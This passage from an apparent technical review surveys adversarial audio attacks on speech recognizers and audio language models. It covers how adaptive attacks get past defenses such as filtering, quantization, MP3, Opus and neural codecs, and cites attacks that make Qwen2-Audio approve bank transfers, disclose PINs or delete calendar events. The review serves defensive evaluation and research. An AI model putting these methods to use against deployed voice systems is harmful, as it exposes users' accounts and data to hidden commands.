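| Quantization, step 256 | Yang and colleagues | -36.1 dB | -11.0 dB | 25.0 dB | 18 |
| Shelf filters | Hussain and colleagues | -45.3 dB | -44.1 dB | 1.2 dB | 1.1 |
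| Quantization, 6 bits (step 1,024) | Hussain and colleagues | -45.3 dB | -36.7 dB | 8.6 dB | 2.7 |
| Downsampling to 6 kHz | Hussain and colleagues | -45.3 dB | -32.7 dB | 12.6 dB | 4.3 |
| Linear prediction | Hussain and colleagues | -45.3 dB | -16.7 dB | 28.6 dB | 27 |
| Mel inversion | Hussain and colleagues | -45.3 dB | -15.1 dB | 30.2 dB | 32 |

Carlini and Wagner report only the increases, so the levels in their two rows assume a starting point of -31 dB, their average without a defense. They don't give the MP3 bitrate, the number of recordings or the success rate. Still, their 15 dB increase for MP3 is plausible, since Olivier and Raj's attack on DeepSpeech2 had to be 11 dB louder, measured by signal-to-noise ratio, to get through MP3.

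The rows from Yang and colleagues are for 50 LibriSpeech recordings. On 50 Common Voice recordings, the increases were within about 1 dB of the LibriSpeech figures. The attack succeeded on 90% to 92% of recordings with downsampling, 96% to 98% with the median filter and 98% to 100% with quantization. Yang and colleagues give no success rate for the mean filter.

The two downsampling results agree quite well, even though they come from different sampling rates and attacks. Surprisingly, attacks had to be barely any louder to get past the shelf filters, although these filters turn down high frequencies that downsampling removes.

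Much of this is probably due to DeepSpeech taking the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, which makes a perturbation's effect depend on its size relative to the speech in that band. Suppose the speech has an amplitude of 100 in some high band and the perturbation raises it to 110, a change of 0.8 dB. A filter that divides everything in the band by 32 reduces these amplitudes to 3.1 and 3.4, still a 0.8 dB change. Downsampling deletes the band, so the attacker has to work at lower frequencies, where speech is louder and the same relative change takes a larger perturbation.

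This doesn't explain everything. Mean smoothing also turns down most frequencies without deleting them, and it cost the attacker 10 dB.

### What counts as breaking WaveGuard

The attack behind the WaveGuard figures had a harder task than the others, because its recording had to produce the target phrase both before and after the transformation. Hussain and colleagues gave the losses for the two versions equal weight and ran the attack for 5,000 steps. Each time both transcripts matched the target exactly, the attack lowered its limit on the peak by a fifth, or 1.9 dB.

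The researchers first limited the perturbation to 500 on the 16-bit scale. This was enough to defeat the three simpler transformations. The system transcribed the attacker's exact phrase for 72% of recordings after the shelf filters, 78% after downsampling and 81% after quantization. Mel inversion and linear prediction withstood the attack at that level, so the researchers raised the limit to 1,000 and then to 4,000.

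Hussain and colleagues count a transformation as completely broken when the detector's AUC falls to 0.5, the level of random guessing, or below. With quantization, the AUC fell to 0.11, so the attacked recording had a more stable transcript than the ordinary one in almost nine out of ten pairs. The attacker had optimized the recording both with and without quantization, while an ordinary recording loses a few letters when coarsely quantized.

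A defender could reverse the rule and flag recordings whose transcripts agree too closely, which would give an AUC of 0.89 on these attacks. But an attacker who knew about the reversed rule could leave a few letters wrong in the second transcript, which would make the attack easier.

The next table shows how the two stronger transformations failed against the adaptive attacks. The column for attacks that pass the detector is calculated from the published accuracy figures. At the same thresholds, the detector flagged none of the 100 clean recordings, so all its errors here were missed attacks.

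| Transformation | Mean peak | Relative loudness | Exact phrase, original audio | Exact phrase, transformed audio | Attacks that pass the detector | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel inversion | 500 | -29.4 dB | 34% | 0% | 9% | 0.97 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | -23.5 dB | 53% | 0% | 32% | 0.92 |
| Mel inversion | 2,461 | -15.1 dB | 100% | 31% | 100% | 0.48 |
| Linear prediction | 500 | -29.4 dB | 43% | 0% | 28% | 0.94 |
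| Linear prediction | 1,000 | -23.5 dB | 72% | 0% | 55% | 0.77 |
| Linear prediction | 2,167 | -16.7 dB | 100% | 73% | 100% | 0.21 |

Mel inversion counts as broken at a peak of 2,461, although only 31% of the transformed recordings were transcribed as the exact phrase. This is fair for a detector, because the original audio was transcribed as the phrase every time, and the transcripts of the transformed audio had an average of 8% of their characters wrong, far below the 33% that triggers an alarm.

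An operator who used mel inversion for recovery would act on the transformed audio alone, and would have received the exact phrase from 31% of these recordings. But an attacker facing that system would have to control only one transcript instead of two. The loudness needed to get past mel inversion in that setting is unknown and could well be lower.

The AUC standard can also make a defense look stronger than it is. With linear prediction and a peak of 1,000, the AUC was 0.77, yet 55 of the 100 attacks passed the detector and 72 produced the exact phrase from the original audio, so at least 27 did both. An attacker who can choose which recording to use needs only one of them. For that attacker, linear prediction raises the required loudness by at most 22 dB (from -45.3 to -23.5 dB), not 29 dB.

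Turning up the volume of an ordinary attack doesn't work. Hussain and colleagues took perturbations computed against undefended DeepSpeech and scaled them up to peaks between 1,000 and 8,000. Even at 8,000, or -5.4 dB, the detector still classified at least 98.5% of recordings correctly with either transformation. Transcriptions of the transformed audio were far from the target phrase, with 80% to 92% of the characters wrong on average. So the attacker needs both extra loudness and a perturbation designed for the transformation.

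### Two prices for quantization

The two quantization results are hard to reconcile at first. Yang and colleagues had to make their attack 25 dB louder to get past a step of 256, while Hussain and colleagues needed an increase of less than 9 dB to get past a step four times as coarse.

The main difference is that Yang and colleagues changed samples only by multiples of 256, while Hussain and colleagues could change a sample by just enough to cross a rounding boundary.

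The perturbation had an average peak of 215, while the quantizer's step was 1,024. In loud passages, about 42% of samples lie within 215 of a boundary between steps. Each sample that crosses a boundary jumps by 1,024 in the quantizer's output, so the quantizer amplifies the change almost fivefold or more. If the attack had changed samples by whole steps, the smallest possible change would have been 1,024, which is 13.6 dB louder than 215.

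The restriction to whole steps doesn't fully explain the 25 dB. Based on the WaveGuard figures, recordings in the Common Voice test set have an average peak of roughly 14,800, so a single step of 256 is at about -35 dB, close to the loudness of an attack on the undefended recognizer. The attack by Yang and colleagues ended at -9.5 dB on Common Voice, which is a peak of nearly 5,000, or about 19 steps.

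One possible reason is that their optimizer took steps that were too large. Carlini and Wagner used a learning rate of 10, which moves a sample by about 10 in a typical early update. If Yang and colleagues kept that setting after multiplying the perturbation by 256, the same update would have moved a sample by about 2,560. They don't report the learning rate, so this is a guess.

They also say that the attack on quantization adds only a small perturbation that listeners can ignore. Their measurements don't support that, since this was by far the loudest of their attacks. The lower figure for the added loudness is the better estimate, because it comes from a quieter perturbation that got past a coarser quantizer.

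### Every level is an upper bound

The case of quantization applies more widely. Let L*(g) be the relative loudness of the quietest perturbation that gets past a transformation g. An attack that succeeds at some level L proves that

$$L^*(g) \le L$$

and nothing more. A better attack may succeed at a lower level, and no experiment with a particular attack can rule that out.

These levels can fall when the attack is improved. When Carlini and Wagner replaced the CTC loss with a more refined one, their average fell from -31 to -38 dB on the same recordings, although the result worked reliably only with greedy decoding. With linear prediction, the identity stand-in failed even at +2.1 dB, while a differentiable copy succeeded at -16.7 dB. Changing only the backward pass therefore made a difference of almost 19 dB, which is larger than most of the increases in the first table.

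The WaveGuard attack could probably be made quieter too. It aimed for an exact match in both transcripts, but it could have put more weight on the original audio and stopped once the other transcript was under the alarm threshold.

The increase in decibels is less certain than the level, because it is the difference between two upper bounds. A better attack would reduce the increase if it lowered only the defended level, and raise it if it lowered only the undefended level. Undefended levels vary a lot. Carlini and Wagner got an average of -31 dB on the first 100 Common Voice test recordings, and Hussain and colleagues got -45.3 dB on the same 100 with an attack closely based on theirs. Measured from -31 dB, the increase for mel inversion would be 16 dB instead of 30.

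Shorter target phrases explain only a little of this gap. Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character adds about 0.1 dB, so even a target 30 characters shorter would lower the level by only 3 dB. The two teams may also have used different versions of DeepSpeech. Comparing increases within one paper is safer than comparing levels across papers.

A lower bound on the perturbation an attacker needs would require a proof. Olivier and Raj have one for added random noise, but it covers typical changes of only about 3 on the 16-bit scale. These papers contain no such proof for MP3, mel inversion or linear prediction, so the perturbation needed against those defenses could be anywhere below the measured peaks.

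### Codecs in speaker recognition

None of these three papers tested an adaptive attack on AAC or a speech codec. The nearest measurements come from speaker recognition, where an attack succeeds if the system names any wrong speaker. The increases in loudness therefore can't be compared directly with those needed to make DeepSpeech transcribe a chosen phrase.

Most of the attacks by Chen and colleagues had a fixed limit on the perturbation, and the identity stand-in failed against codecs at constant bitrates. But one attack had no limit and instead minimized the perturbation's energy while trying to make the system name the wrong person, so it can show how much energy a perturbation needs to get through a codec.

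This attack had a signal-to-noise ratio of 53.0 dB without a defense, 34.7 dB against constant-bitrate MP3 and 32.7 dB against constant-bitrate AAC. The attacker therefore needed a perturbation with about 8 times the amplitude for MP3 and 10 times for AAC. Chen and colleagues note that the 18.3 dB drop for MP3 is close to the 15 dB that Carlini and Wagner found.

With variable bitrates, the ratio fell by at most 4.1 dB, or a factor of 1.6. Preparing the attack for the codec lowered the system's accuracy by 70 percentage points with AAC and 60 with MP3, from just under 90% in both cases, though the attack still failed some of the time.

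Attacks on the constant-bitrate codecs probably don't need to be as much louder as these figures suggest. Chen and colleagues also ran the attack without any codec, but continued it until the system was wrong by a wider margin. At a ratio of 42.1 dB, this attack fooled the system on 71% of recordings behind constant-bitrate MP3 and 49% behind constant-bitrate AAC. It was 11 dB louder than the basic attack, while the attack prepared for the codecs was 18 to 20 dB louder. The two attacks' success rates may not match exactly, but the comparison is further evidence that the identity function was a poor stand-in for the codecs.

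In these experiments, attacks had to be loudest against a defense that combined adversarial training with random clustering of the feature frames. To succeed almost every time, the attack had to lower the signal-to-noise ratio to 15.6 dB, compared with 55.9 dB for the same type of network without either defense. The difference of about 40 dB is a hundredfold increase in the amplitude of the adversarial noise. Adversarial training alone accounts for about 19 dB of it.

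At 15.6 dB, an automatic estimate of speech quality fell to 1.4 on a scale whose maximum is 4.5, so this defense made the attack much easier to hear.

### Later attacks that got through without adapting

Some later attacks got past these transformations even though they were not designed to counter them. *PhantomSound* (2023) attacks commercial recognizers using only queries. Downsampling lowered its success rate from 100% to 92% on Microsoft's recognizer, 88% on Amazon's, 71% on IBM's and 63% on Google's. A low-pass filter had hardly any effect. Quantization affected only IBM's recognizer, where the success rate was 73% with a step of 256 and 47% with a step of 1,024.

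*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack that never queries its target. It computes the perturbation on a varied set of other recognizers and relies on it to fool the target too. More than 95% of its attacks still worked after resampling to 14,000, 12,000 or 10,000 samples a second. This is a milder test than the DeepSpeech ones, since even the lowest rate preserves all frequencies below 5,000 Hz.

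A perturbation that has to work on an unfamiliar recognizer can't depend on fine details of one network. Surviving a filter or a resampler probably takes some of the same robustness, so an attacker who made the perturbation louder to make it work on other recognizers has already added part of the extra loudness needed to get past these defenses.

Liao and colleagues attacked Whisper with synthesized speech that they had not adapted to either WaveGuard or a low-pass filter. Whisper's word error rate was 57% with WaveGuard and 68% with the filter.

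But this attack only causes errors, while the figures in the first table are for attacks that make the recognizer output a chosen phrase. Those figures also all come from DeepSpeech, so they may not hold for Whisper or other current recognizers.

### Is a louder attack a defeated one?

Hussain and colleagues conclude that an attacker can get past mel inversion and linear prediction only with perturbations that people can hear. That is very likely true of these recordings, where the perturbations were at levels of -15 to -17 dB. It is harder to say whether people will notice the perturbations and whether that matters.

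Peak level is a poor measure of how audible an attack is. Hussain and colleagues list a maximum peak of 400 for the attacks by Qin's team and 100 for those by Carlini and Wagner, a difference of 12 dB. Yet they describe the inaudible attack by Qin's team as effectively imperceptible and Carlini and Wagner's as only partly so. The attack by Qin's team is harder to hear because it places its sound where the speech masks it.

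Peak level can also understate how loud the perturbation is. The attack on WaveGuard put no penalty on the perturbation's total energy and moved every sample by the same amount at each step, so many samples may have ended up near the limit. Suppose the speech peaks at 14,800 and has a root mean square level of 1,480. In the worst case, a perturbation that sits at plus or minus 2,461 throughout would have almost three times the energy of the speech, even though its relative loudness, which compares only peaks, is about -15 dB.

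Yang and colleagues treat perturbations between -45 and -15 dB as tolerable to human ears. This range is the 95% interval for the perturbations that Carlini and Wagner needed without a defense, so it measures how loud their attacks were, not which of them a listener would accept. Chen and colleagues admit that nobody knows how well their own measures, including the estimate of speech quality, match human hearing.

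For some attacks, comparing waveforms makes no sense. Liao and colleagues resynthesize the whole recording, which can change almost every sample, and they say that matching the size of their changes to that of an added perturbation would not be meaningful. Their ten listeners still judged 86% of the pairs of clean and attacked recordings indistinguishable. If a synthesizer can hide changes this well, a defense that forces larger changes to the waveform doesn't necessarily make the attack more noticeable.

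An attacker may not need to hide the perturbation. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* that the recording only has to be plausible, meaning that a listener trained for the job would believe it came from an ordinary source such as a noisy phone line. They consider true imperceptibility impossible to verify because it depends on the listener, the equipment, the volume and the background noise. Their attacks on speaker identification systems used larger perturbations than earlier attacks, but listeners found the recordings at least as plausible as the earlier ones.

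How plausible a recording sounds depends on the setting, which sometimes helps the defender. When Travers and colleagues played commands hidden in songs, listeners with minimal training called the recordings abnormal 93.7% of the time. A bank that asks customers to speak doesn't expect music, however well the music hides the command. Steady hiss on a phone call would attract much less attention.

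Loudness matters for targeted attacks even though the attacks on DeepSpeech worked only as digital files, which a service may transcribe without anyone playing them. If nobody will ever hear the recording, an attacker who wants a command in the transcript can simply record the command. Hiding it in other speech is useful mainly when a person might listen, either at the time or later, after something has gone wrong. A transformation that makes the perturbation obvious therefore removes much of the reason for a targeted attack.

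This is less true when the attacker only wants to prevent transcription. Someone who wants to keep an automatic system from transcribing a phone call needs the other person to understand the words, but that person may not mind some noise. Similarly, website visitors can hear the perturbation in Hossen and Hei's audio puzzles and still solve them. Making the perturbation 15 dB louder is a real obstacle to such attackers only if it makes the speech hard for people to understand.

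## Neural codecs: a narrower bottleneck and the attacks on it

Engineers wrote the rules that determine what MP3 and Opus keep, whereas a neural codec learns its rules from recordings. One network, the encoder, reduces each moment of sound to a vector (a list of numbers). A quantizer replaces the vector with entries from learned tables, and a second network, the decoder, turns those entries back into a waveform. The vectors before quantization make up the codec's latent space.

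Most of the experiments use EnCodec, the Descript Audio Codec (DAC) or Mimi, from the research lab Kyutai. At 4.5 kbit/s, EnCodec encodes a four-second clip in 18,000 bits, compared with about a million uncompressed. To survive, a perturbation has to be encoded in those 18,000 bits along with the speech.

### Residual vector quantization

To describe each vector with 60 bits, a quantizer with a single table would need 2<sup>60</sup> entries, far too many to store. Residual vector quantization uses several small tables, called codebooks, one after another. The first gives a rough match, the second encodes the error left by the first, and so on. Prescott and colleagues write each step as

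$$q_k = \underset{e \in C_k}{\arg\min} \; \|r_k - e\|_2, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k$$

where r<sub>1</sub> is the encoder's output, C<sub>k</sub> is the k-th codebook and q<sub>k</sub> is the entry closest to what remains. The decoder receives the sum of the chosen entries.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and there are two codebooks of four entries each.

| Codebook | Entries |
|---|---|
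| First | (4, 0), (0, 4), (-4, 0), (0, -4) |
| Second | (1, 1), (-1, 1), (-1, -1), (1, -1) |

The encoder outputs (3.2, 0.6). The closest entry in the first codebook is (4, 0), which leaves a remainder of (-0.8, 0.6). The closest entry to that remainder in the second codebook is (-1, 1), so the decoder receives the sum of the two entries, (3, 1). The error is about 0.45, compared with 1.0 using the first codebook alone. The two codebooks store four entries each, and these eight entries give 16 possible outputs.

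Suppose a perturbation lowers the second number by 0.5, to 0.1. The remainder becomes (-0.8, 0.1), which is still closest to (-1, 1), so the decoder still receives (3, 1) and the perturbation is gone. If the perturbation lowers the second number by 0.7 instead, to -0.1, the closest entry becomes (-1, -1). The decoder then receives (3, -1), so the second number it receives has changed by 2 rather than 0.7.

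EnCodec produces 75 vectors a second. At 4.5 kbit/s it encodes each vector with six codebooks, using 10 bits to choose an entry from each, so each codebook has 1,024 entries. The number of codebooks in use is the depth of the code, and a greater depth makes the code finer.

### Why a learned code looked like a better filter

Plain rounding preserves small changes on average because its levels are evenly spaced. A learned codebook instead has entries fitted to the sounds in its training recordings. If a perturbation pushes speech towards sounds that never occur in ordinary recordings, the codebook may have no entry for them, and the quantizer will pick one that represents ordinary sound. The same argument was made earlier for JPEG, but a learned codebook is a much better model of ordinary input.

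The decoder also helps, because it has learned to produce realistic sound from very few bits. Prescott and colleagues took recordings that had been attacked and compressed and scored them with PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality on which an unaltered recording scores 4.64. MP3 at 8 kbit/s scored 1.5 and Opus at 4.5 kbit/s scored 1.4, while the three neural codecs scored between 2.5 and 3.4 at about the same bitrate as Opus. With a neural codec, a defender could therefore compress speech heavily and still keep it recognizable.

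### Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 behind a neural codec

In the first, non-adaptive test, Prescott and colleagues attacked 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings with untargeted perturbations of at most 0.001 of full scale, computed without regard to any codec. They then compressed the recordings and transcribed them with the "base" versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The table gives the word error rates.

| Treatment | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
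|---|---|---|
| No attack, no codec | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attack, no codec | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attack, MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attack, Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attack, EnCodec (6 codebooks) | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Attack, DAC (6 codebooks) | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Attack, Mimi (32 codebooks) | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The neural codecs undid most of the attack's damage to both recognizers. MP3 and Opus halved Whisper's error rate but left wav2vec 2.0 making more errors than the attack alone had caused.

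When the audio first passes through MP3 or Opus, both recognizers get 17% to 20% of the words wrong, although the attack hurt Whisper far more than wav2vec 2.0, so most of those errors probably come from the compression itself. MP3 ran at 8 kbit/s, the lowest bitrate it allows, and Opus at 4.5 kbit/s, below the 6 kbit/s minimum in its specification. Matching bitrates is a fair way to compare codecs, but a defender doesn't care how many bits the filter uses. MP3 at a higher bitrate might have done better.

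The number of codebooks also mattered, because the codec damaged the speech when it used very few and preserved more of the attack when it used many. Whisper often made the fewest errors with a medium number, which looked like a useful guide for setting up such a defense.

The next attack took the codec into account, using BPDA with the identity as the stand-in and averaging over eight slightly noisy copies of the recording. Prescott and colleagues ran it on 500 of the recordings, with larger limits on the perturbation. These are Whisper's word error rates:

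| Codec | Limit 0.005 | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 59% | 105% | 107% |
| Opus | 22% | 33% | 55% |
| EnCodec | 7.1% | 11.2% | 24.7% |
| DAC | 7.0% | 8.7% | 16.1% |
| Mimi | 7.0% | 10.8% | 23.2% |

The adaptive attack defeated MP3 but reached only 7% against the neural codecs, less than the 9% to 11% that the non-adaptive attack had achieved with a fifth of the amplitude. This suggests that the adaptive attack on them was weak, as with the constant-bitrate codecs in speaker recognition, so the neural codecs' apparent advantage over MP3 may not be real.

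### Softening the codebook

The identity is a crude stand-in here because it replaces the whole codec, including two large networks whose gradients are perfectly usable. Only the choice of codebook entries lacks a gradient. Prescott and colleagues therefore kept the networks and softened the choice. While computing the attack, they replaced the closest entry with a weighted average of all the entries in the codebook, giving entry e<sub>j</sub> a weight proportional to

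$$\exp\left(-\|r - e_j\|^2 / \tau\right)$$

The parameter τ sets how soft the choice is. As τ approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to the closest entry, as in the real quantizer.

For the remainder (-0.8, 0.6) from the example, with τ set to 1, the entry (-1, 1) gets 88% of the weight, and the weighted average of all four entries is (-0.92, 0.83). If the remainder's second number drops from 0.6 to 0.5, the average moves to (-0.92, 0.76). The real quantizer would return (-1, 1) both times, so the attacker would have no gradient to follow.

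This attack generally caused the most errors when tested on the real codecs, especially at shallow and medium depths. Medium depths largely lost their advantage. The error rate now mostly fell or stayed flat as the number of codebooks increased, except for DAC with Whisper.

So the best depth in the first test was best only against an attacker who ignored the codec. The trend that makes deep codes look safer may be no more reliable, since softening 32 codebooks in a row could give a poorer gradient than softening four. Prescott and colleagues used one softening schedule throughout and say that their results are not worst-case estimates. They also tested only untargeted attacks, so their figures don't measure how hard it is to force a chosen phrase through a neural codec.

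### EnCodec in front of an audio language model

An audio language model takes a recording as input and produces text. If a company connects one to a calendar or a bank account, an attacker who forces the model to output a particular phrase can trigger an action in that account or calendar.

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) computed noises of two to four seconds that made the model Qwen2-Audio output commands such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". Every attempt worked when they fed the file directly to the model. They also prepared a noise for playing through the air by averaging over time shifts, added noise and missing frequency bands. It worked ten times out of ten when played on a laptop and recorded with a phone.

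They then used the phrase "Hey Qwen" to test defenses that the noise had not been designed to withstand. EnCodec did best: the attack never worked at 1.5, 3, 6 or 12 kbit/s. At 24 kbit/s, the original file worked half the time and the phone recording never worked. By comparison, the original file worked every time after a 20% change in sampling rate and 70% of the time after full-strength noise reduction.

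This evidence is too thin to show that the defense is strong. The percentages come from ten random draws of the model's output for one phrase, apparently with a single noise. The noise contained no speech, and there is no particular reason to expect a codec trained on ordinary sound to reproduce it well. Sadasivan and colleagues expect adaptive attacks to succeed. They point out that their noise failed under time shifts until they included shifts in the optimization.

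### Perturbations made in a codec's latent space

The adaptive attack came a year later, in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026). Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues argue that earlier work focused on what a codec discards and neglected what it preserves. They changed the vectors in EnCodec's latent space and decoded them into sound, instead of adding a signal to the waveform. The decoder mostly produces sound that codecs preserve, so other codecs should preserve it too. They also optimized the perturbation over a range of Opus bitrates.

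The attacks targeted three open audio language models: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. In one scenario, a recorded banking request made the model approve a transfer or disclose a PIN. In another, the model strongly recommended a candidate after a weak job interview, and in a third, it gave a false verdict about the origin or copyright of music. An attack counted as successful only if the exact target text appeared in the output.

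For comparison, they ran a waveform attack with the same Opus preparation and the same signal-to-noise ratio. These are the success rates for 50 banking recordings on Qwen2-Audio:

| Compression | Latent perturbation | Waveform perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 kbit/s | 10% | 2% |
| Opus, 24 kbit/s | 44% | 18% |
| Opus, 64 kbit/s | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 192 kbit/s | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, 32 kbit/s | 8% | 10% |
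| MP3, 64 kbit/s | 74% | 22% |
| MP3, 192 kbit/s | 90% | 22% |
| AAC, 64 to 192 kbit/s | 2% | 0% |

The MP3 result is the most damaging for defenders because the attack was not optimized against MP3. An operator who secretly switched from Opus to MP3 at 64 kbit/s or above would have gained almost no extra protection.

Roh and colleagues' waveform figures don't quite support their conclusion that the latent space is what makes the attack robust. Their waveform attack succeeded only 26% of the time at 192 kbit/s, where Opus discards very little, and they don't report its success rate without compression, so it may have been weak to begin with. Sadasivan and colleagues got 100% on the same model with waveform noise, although they used short commands, no speech and five times as many steps.

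Lowering the Opus bitrate from 192 to 24 kbit/s also reduced the number of successful latent perturbations by a larger proportion (from 44 to 22) than the number of successful waveform perturbations (from 13 to 9). The comparison is rough because the 13 may have been unusually easy cases, but it provides no evidence that Opus removes waveform perturbations and leaves latent ones intact.

Their own frequency analysis supports this. Within any one frequency range, Opus preserved latent and waveform perturbations about equally well. But the latent perturbations had 88% of their energy below 4,000 Hz, where codecs use most of their bits, compared with 70% for the waveform ones. EnCodec's decoder causes this by itself, since random changes to the latent vectors also produced sound almost entirely below 4,000 Hz. A waveform attacker could choose the same frequencies directly, as Yakura and Sakuma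 did in 2018, so working in the latent space may be just one convenient way to find a robust perturbation.

*Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) presents a network that generates perturbations in the latent space of DAC, a neural codec, in a few milliseconds each. The attack produced the attacker's chosen label for 78% of one-word commands and the chosen identity in 99.8% of speaker verification trials. The paper doesn't test whether the perturbations survive compression.

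### Where the latent attack failed

On banking speech, AAC stopped almost all of the attacks against Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, but 54% to 66% of those against Qwen2.5-Omni got through. On music, 23% to 89% of the attacks got through across the three models.

Roh and colleagues attribute this to masking. Music has strong bass that hides the perturbation from AAC's model of hearing, and speech doesn't. That fits most of their results but not the Mandarin interviews. With Qwen2-Audio, the attack worked on 7 of 24 uncompressed Mandarin recordings and still on 5 after AAC at 96 kbit/s or more, whereas AAC cut the success rate on English interviews from 92% to 8%. These numbers are small, and codecs also shift recordings slightly in time, which might affect one model more than another. An operator who switched to AAC because of the 2% figure would be relying on an effect that nobody has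 explained well.

A perturbation computed for any of the three models also failed on the other two, so the attacker needs the weights of the exact model under attack. This matters more to an operator than the choice of codec, because companies don't publish the weights of their commercial models.

The attack skips EnCodec's quantizer, and the reported tests cover Opus, MP3 and AAC but not a second pass through the full EnCodec, including its codebooks. Sadasivan and colleagues' result for EnCodec as a filter therefore still stands against the targeted attacks tried on it, but it may well not last, given what happened to the medium depths.

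### Was it the first attack to survive compression?

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner described targeted examples that DeepSpeech still transcribed as the chosen phrase after MP3 compression, though these needed about 15 dB more distortion. Roh and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that no earlier attack had withstood codec compression, and their comparison of earlier work wrongly lists the 2018 attack as never tested on a codec.

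Those attacks perturbed the waveform, so they also contradict the broader claim that codecs discard whatever an attacker adds to it. In 2021, Olivier and Raj made a targeted attack that survived MP3 compression. DeepSpeech also mistranscribed Hossen and Hei's audio puzzles after compression with four codecs, although the puzzles had not been prepared for compression.

Roh and colleagues tested their attack under more conditions than Carlini and Wagner, who tried a single codec on a speech recognizer. Roh and colleagues measured attack success at many bitrates, on audio language models, and with two codecs that were not used to optimize the attack.

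### What a codec has to let through

Behind these results is an argument that doesn't depend on any particular codec. A transformation g has to return ordinary speech nearly unchanged. Call the set of all recordings it returns nearly unchanged S. If the attacker finds a perturbation for which x + δ is also in S, then

$$g(x+\delta) \approx x+\delta \quad\text{and so, usually,}\quad f(g(x+\delta)) = f(x+\delta)$$

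and the defense might as well not be there. For a low-pass filter, S contains every recording with no high frequencies. For a quantizer, it contains every recording whose samples are multiples of the step. For a neural codec, it contains roughly what the decoder can produce.

S has room for much more than the words. A 50-character sentence in DeepSpeech's 28-character alphabet takes about 240 bits to write down, while EnCodec at 4.5 kbit/s uses 18,000 bits for four seconds of speech. The words therefore need only about 1.3% of the code. The rest describes the voice, the pace, the room acoustics and anything else in the recording, which can include a perturbation. A much narrower bottleneck would leave less room for a perturbation, but it would also start to lose words.

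The argument establishes that a channel exists, but not that anything in it will fool the recognizer. A recognizer that agreed with human listeners about every recording in S would be safe behind the codec. Experiments suggest that real recognizers do not always agree with them.

Some of it comes from systems that have a discrete code built in. Many newer models begin with a speech tokenizer, a network that turns speech into codes for a language model to read. If a discrete bottleneck removed perturbations by itself, these systems should resist attack. Zhang and colleagues, whose perturbations reached VibeVoice-ASR without access to its weights, found that they changed 99.9% of the codes from one tokenizer, against 56% for random noise of the same energy. (That tokenizer was among the models they had used to compute the attack.)

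They also trained a small language model to recognize spoken commands from the output of StableToken, a tokenizer built to resist noise. With the features before quantization, the model scored 96.7 on clean speech, 95.4 with random noise and 35.0 under attack. Quantization lowered the score under attack further, to 27.9.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by changing the training. They trained their own tokenizer to produce the same features for noisy speech as for clean speech, and it scored 62.4 under attack. Fine-tuning it on 2,000 attacked recordings raised that to 77.9. The test used the same kind of attack as the fine-tuning and didn't target the new tokenizer, so the score probably overstates its robustness. The gain still fits the argument, because it came from making the system's output match what listeners hear on more recordings in S, not from making S smaller.

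### The price of staying in the channel

Defenders can reasonably reply that a codec keeps what people can hear, so a perturbation that the codec keeps may have to be audible. The attack would then still fool the recognizer, but a listener could tell that something was wrong.

The attack by Roh and colleagues supports this. In the comparison on banking speech, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 5.8 dB, so the speech had less than four times the energy of the perturbation. Without a codec, perturbations can be tiny. The attack in *Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) changed samples by at most 0.0001 of full scale, about 3 steps in 16-bit audio, and made two speech models keep generating until they reached the length limit in 84% and 87% of cases. This goal is different and probably easier, but the difference in loudness is very large.

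The attacked banking recordings had an average PESQ score of 1.7 across the three models. An automatic estimate of intelligibility stayed at 0.90 out of 1, so people could presumably still follow the words. Halving the limit on the latent perturbation raised PESQ to 2.6 but lowered the attack's success rate on Qwen2-Audio after Opus at 64 kbit/s from 80% to 48%.

Roh and colleagues go as far as to say that a perturbation with a PESQ score near 4 could not survive, because it would have to use frequencies that codecs strip. One of their own experiments makes that look too strong. When they built the attack on DAC instead of EnCodec, the altered music scored 3.2. The attack worked on only 7 of 19 clips, compared with all 19 for EnCodec, but the success rate was the same after Opus at 128 kbit/s as with no compression. (PESQ is designed for speech, so its scores for music are less reliable.)

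The signal-to-noise ratio also overstates the distortion added by this kind of attack. A neural codec alters the waveform even when nobody has tampered with the latent vectors, and the ratio counts every difference from the original as noise. For the DAC attack, the ratio was 1.8 dB against the original music and 13.7 dB against the same music passed through DAC without the attack. With EnCodec, the two ratios for music were nearly equal, so the perturbation itself was loud.

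None of these numbers comes from listening tests. An attack that survives processing may not sound bad, since most listeners couldn't tell the synthesized speech of Liao and colleagues from the original. Nobody has reported putting that speech through these codecs, though.

### Would a more realistic codec hold?

The best evidence against the general argument comes from images. Räber and colleagues studied learned image codecs and separated two aims that designers usually combine. The first is to keep each pixel close to the original, which gives a blurred picture at low bitrates. The second is realism, which means making the output look like a natural photograph by inventing plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves.

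One codec, CRDR, has a setting for realism, which made it possible to vary realism while keeping everything else fixed. The table shows how many of 5,000 pictures a standard classifier still labeled correctly after a 400-step attack that used the codec's true gradient.

| Largest change to a pixel | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 2/255 | 19.6% | 36.9% |
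| 4/255 | 7.7% | 19.2% |
| 8/255 | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| 16/255 | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Some of the gap exists before any attack, because the classifier is more accurate on realistic pictures. But at 4/255 it kept 31% of its original accuracy with high realism and 17% with low, so realism also helped against the attack itself. Longer attacks probably wouldn't have closed the gap. With high realism, accuracy at 4/255 fell from 36% after 10 steps to 21% after 100, and only to 19% after 400.

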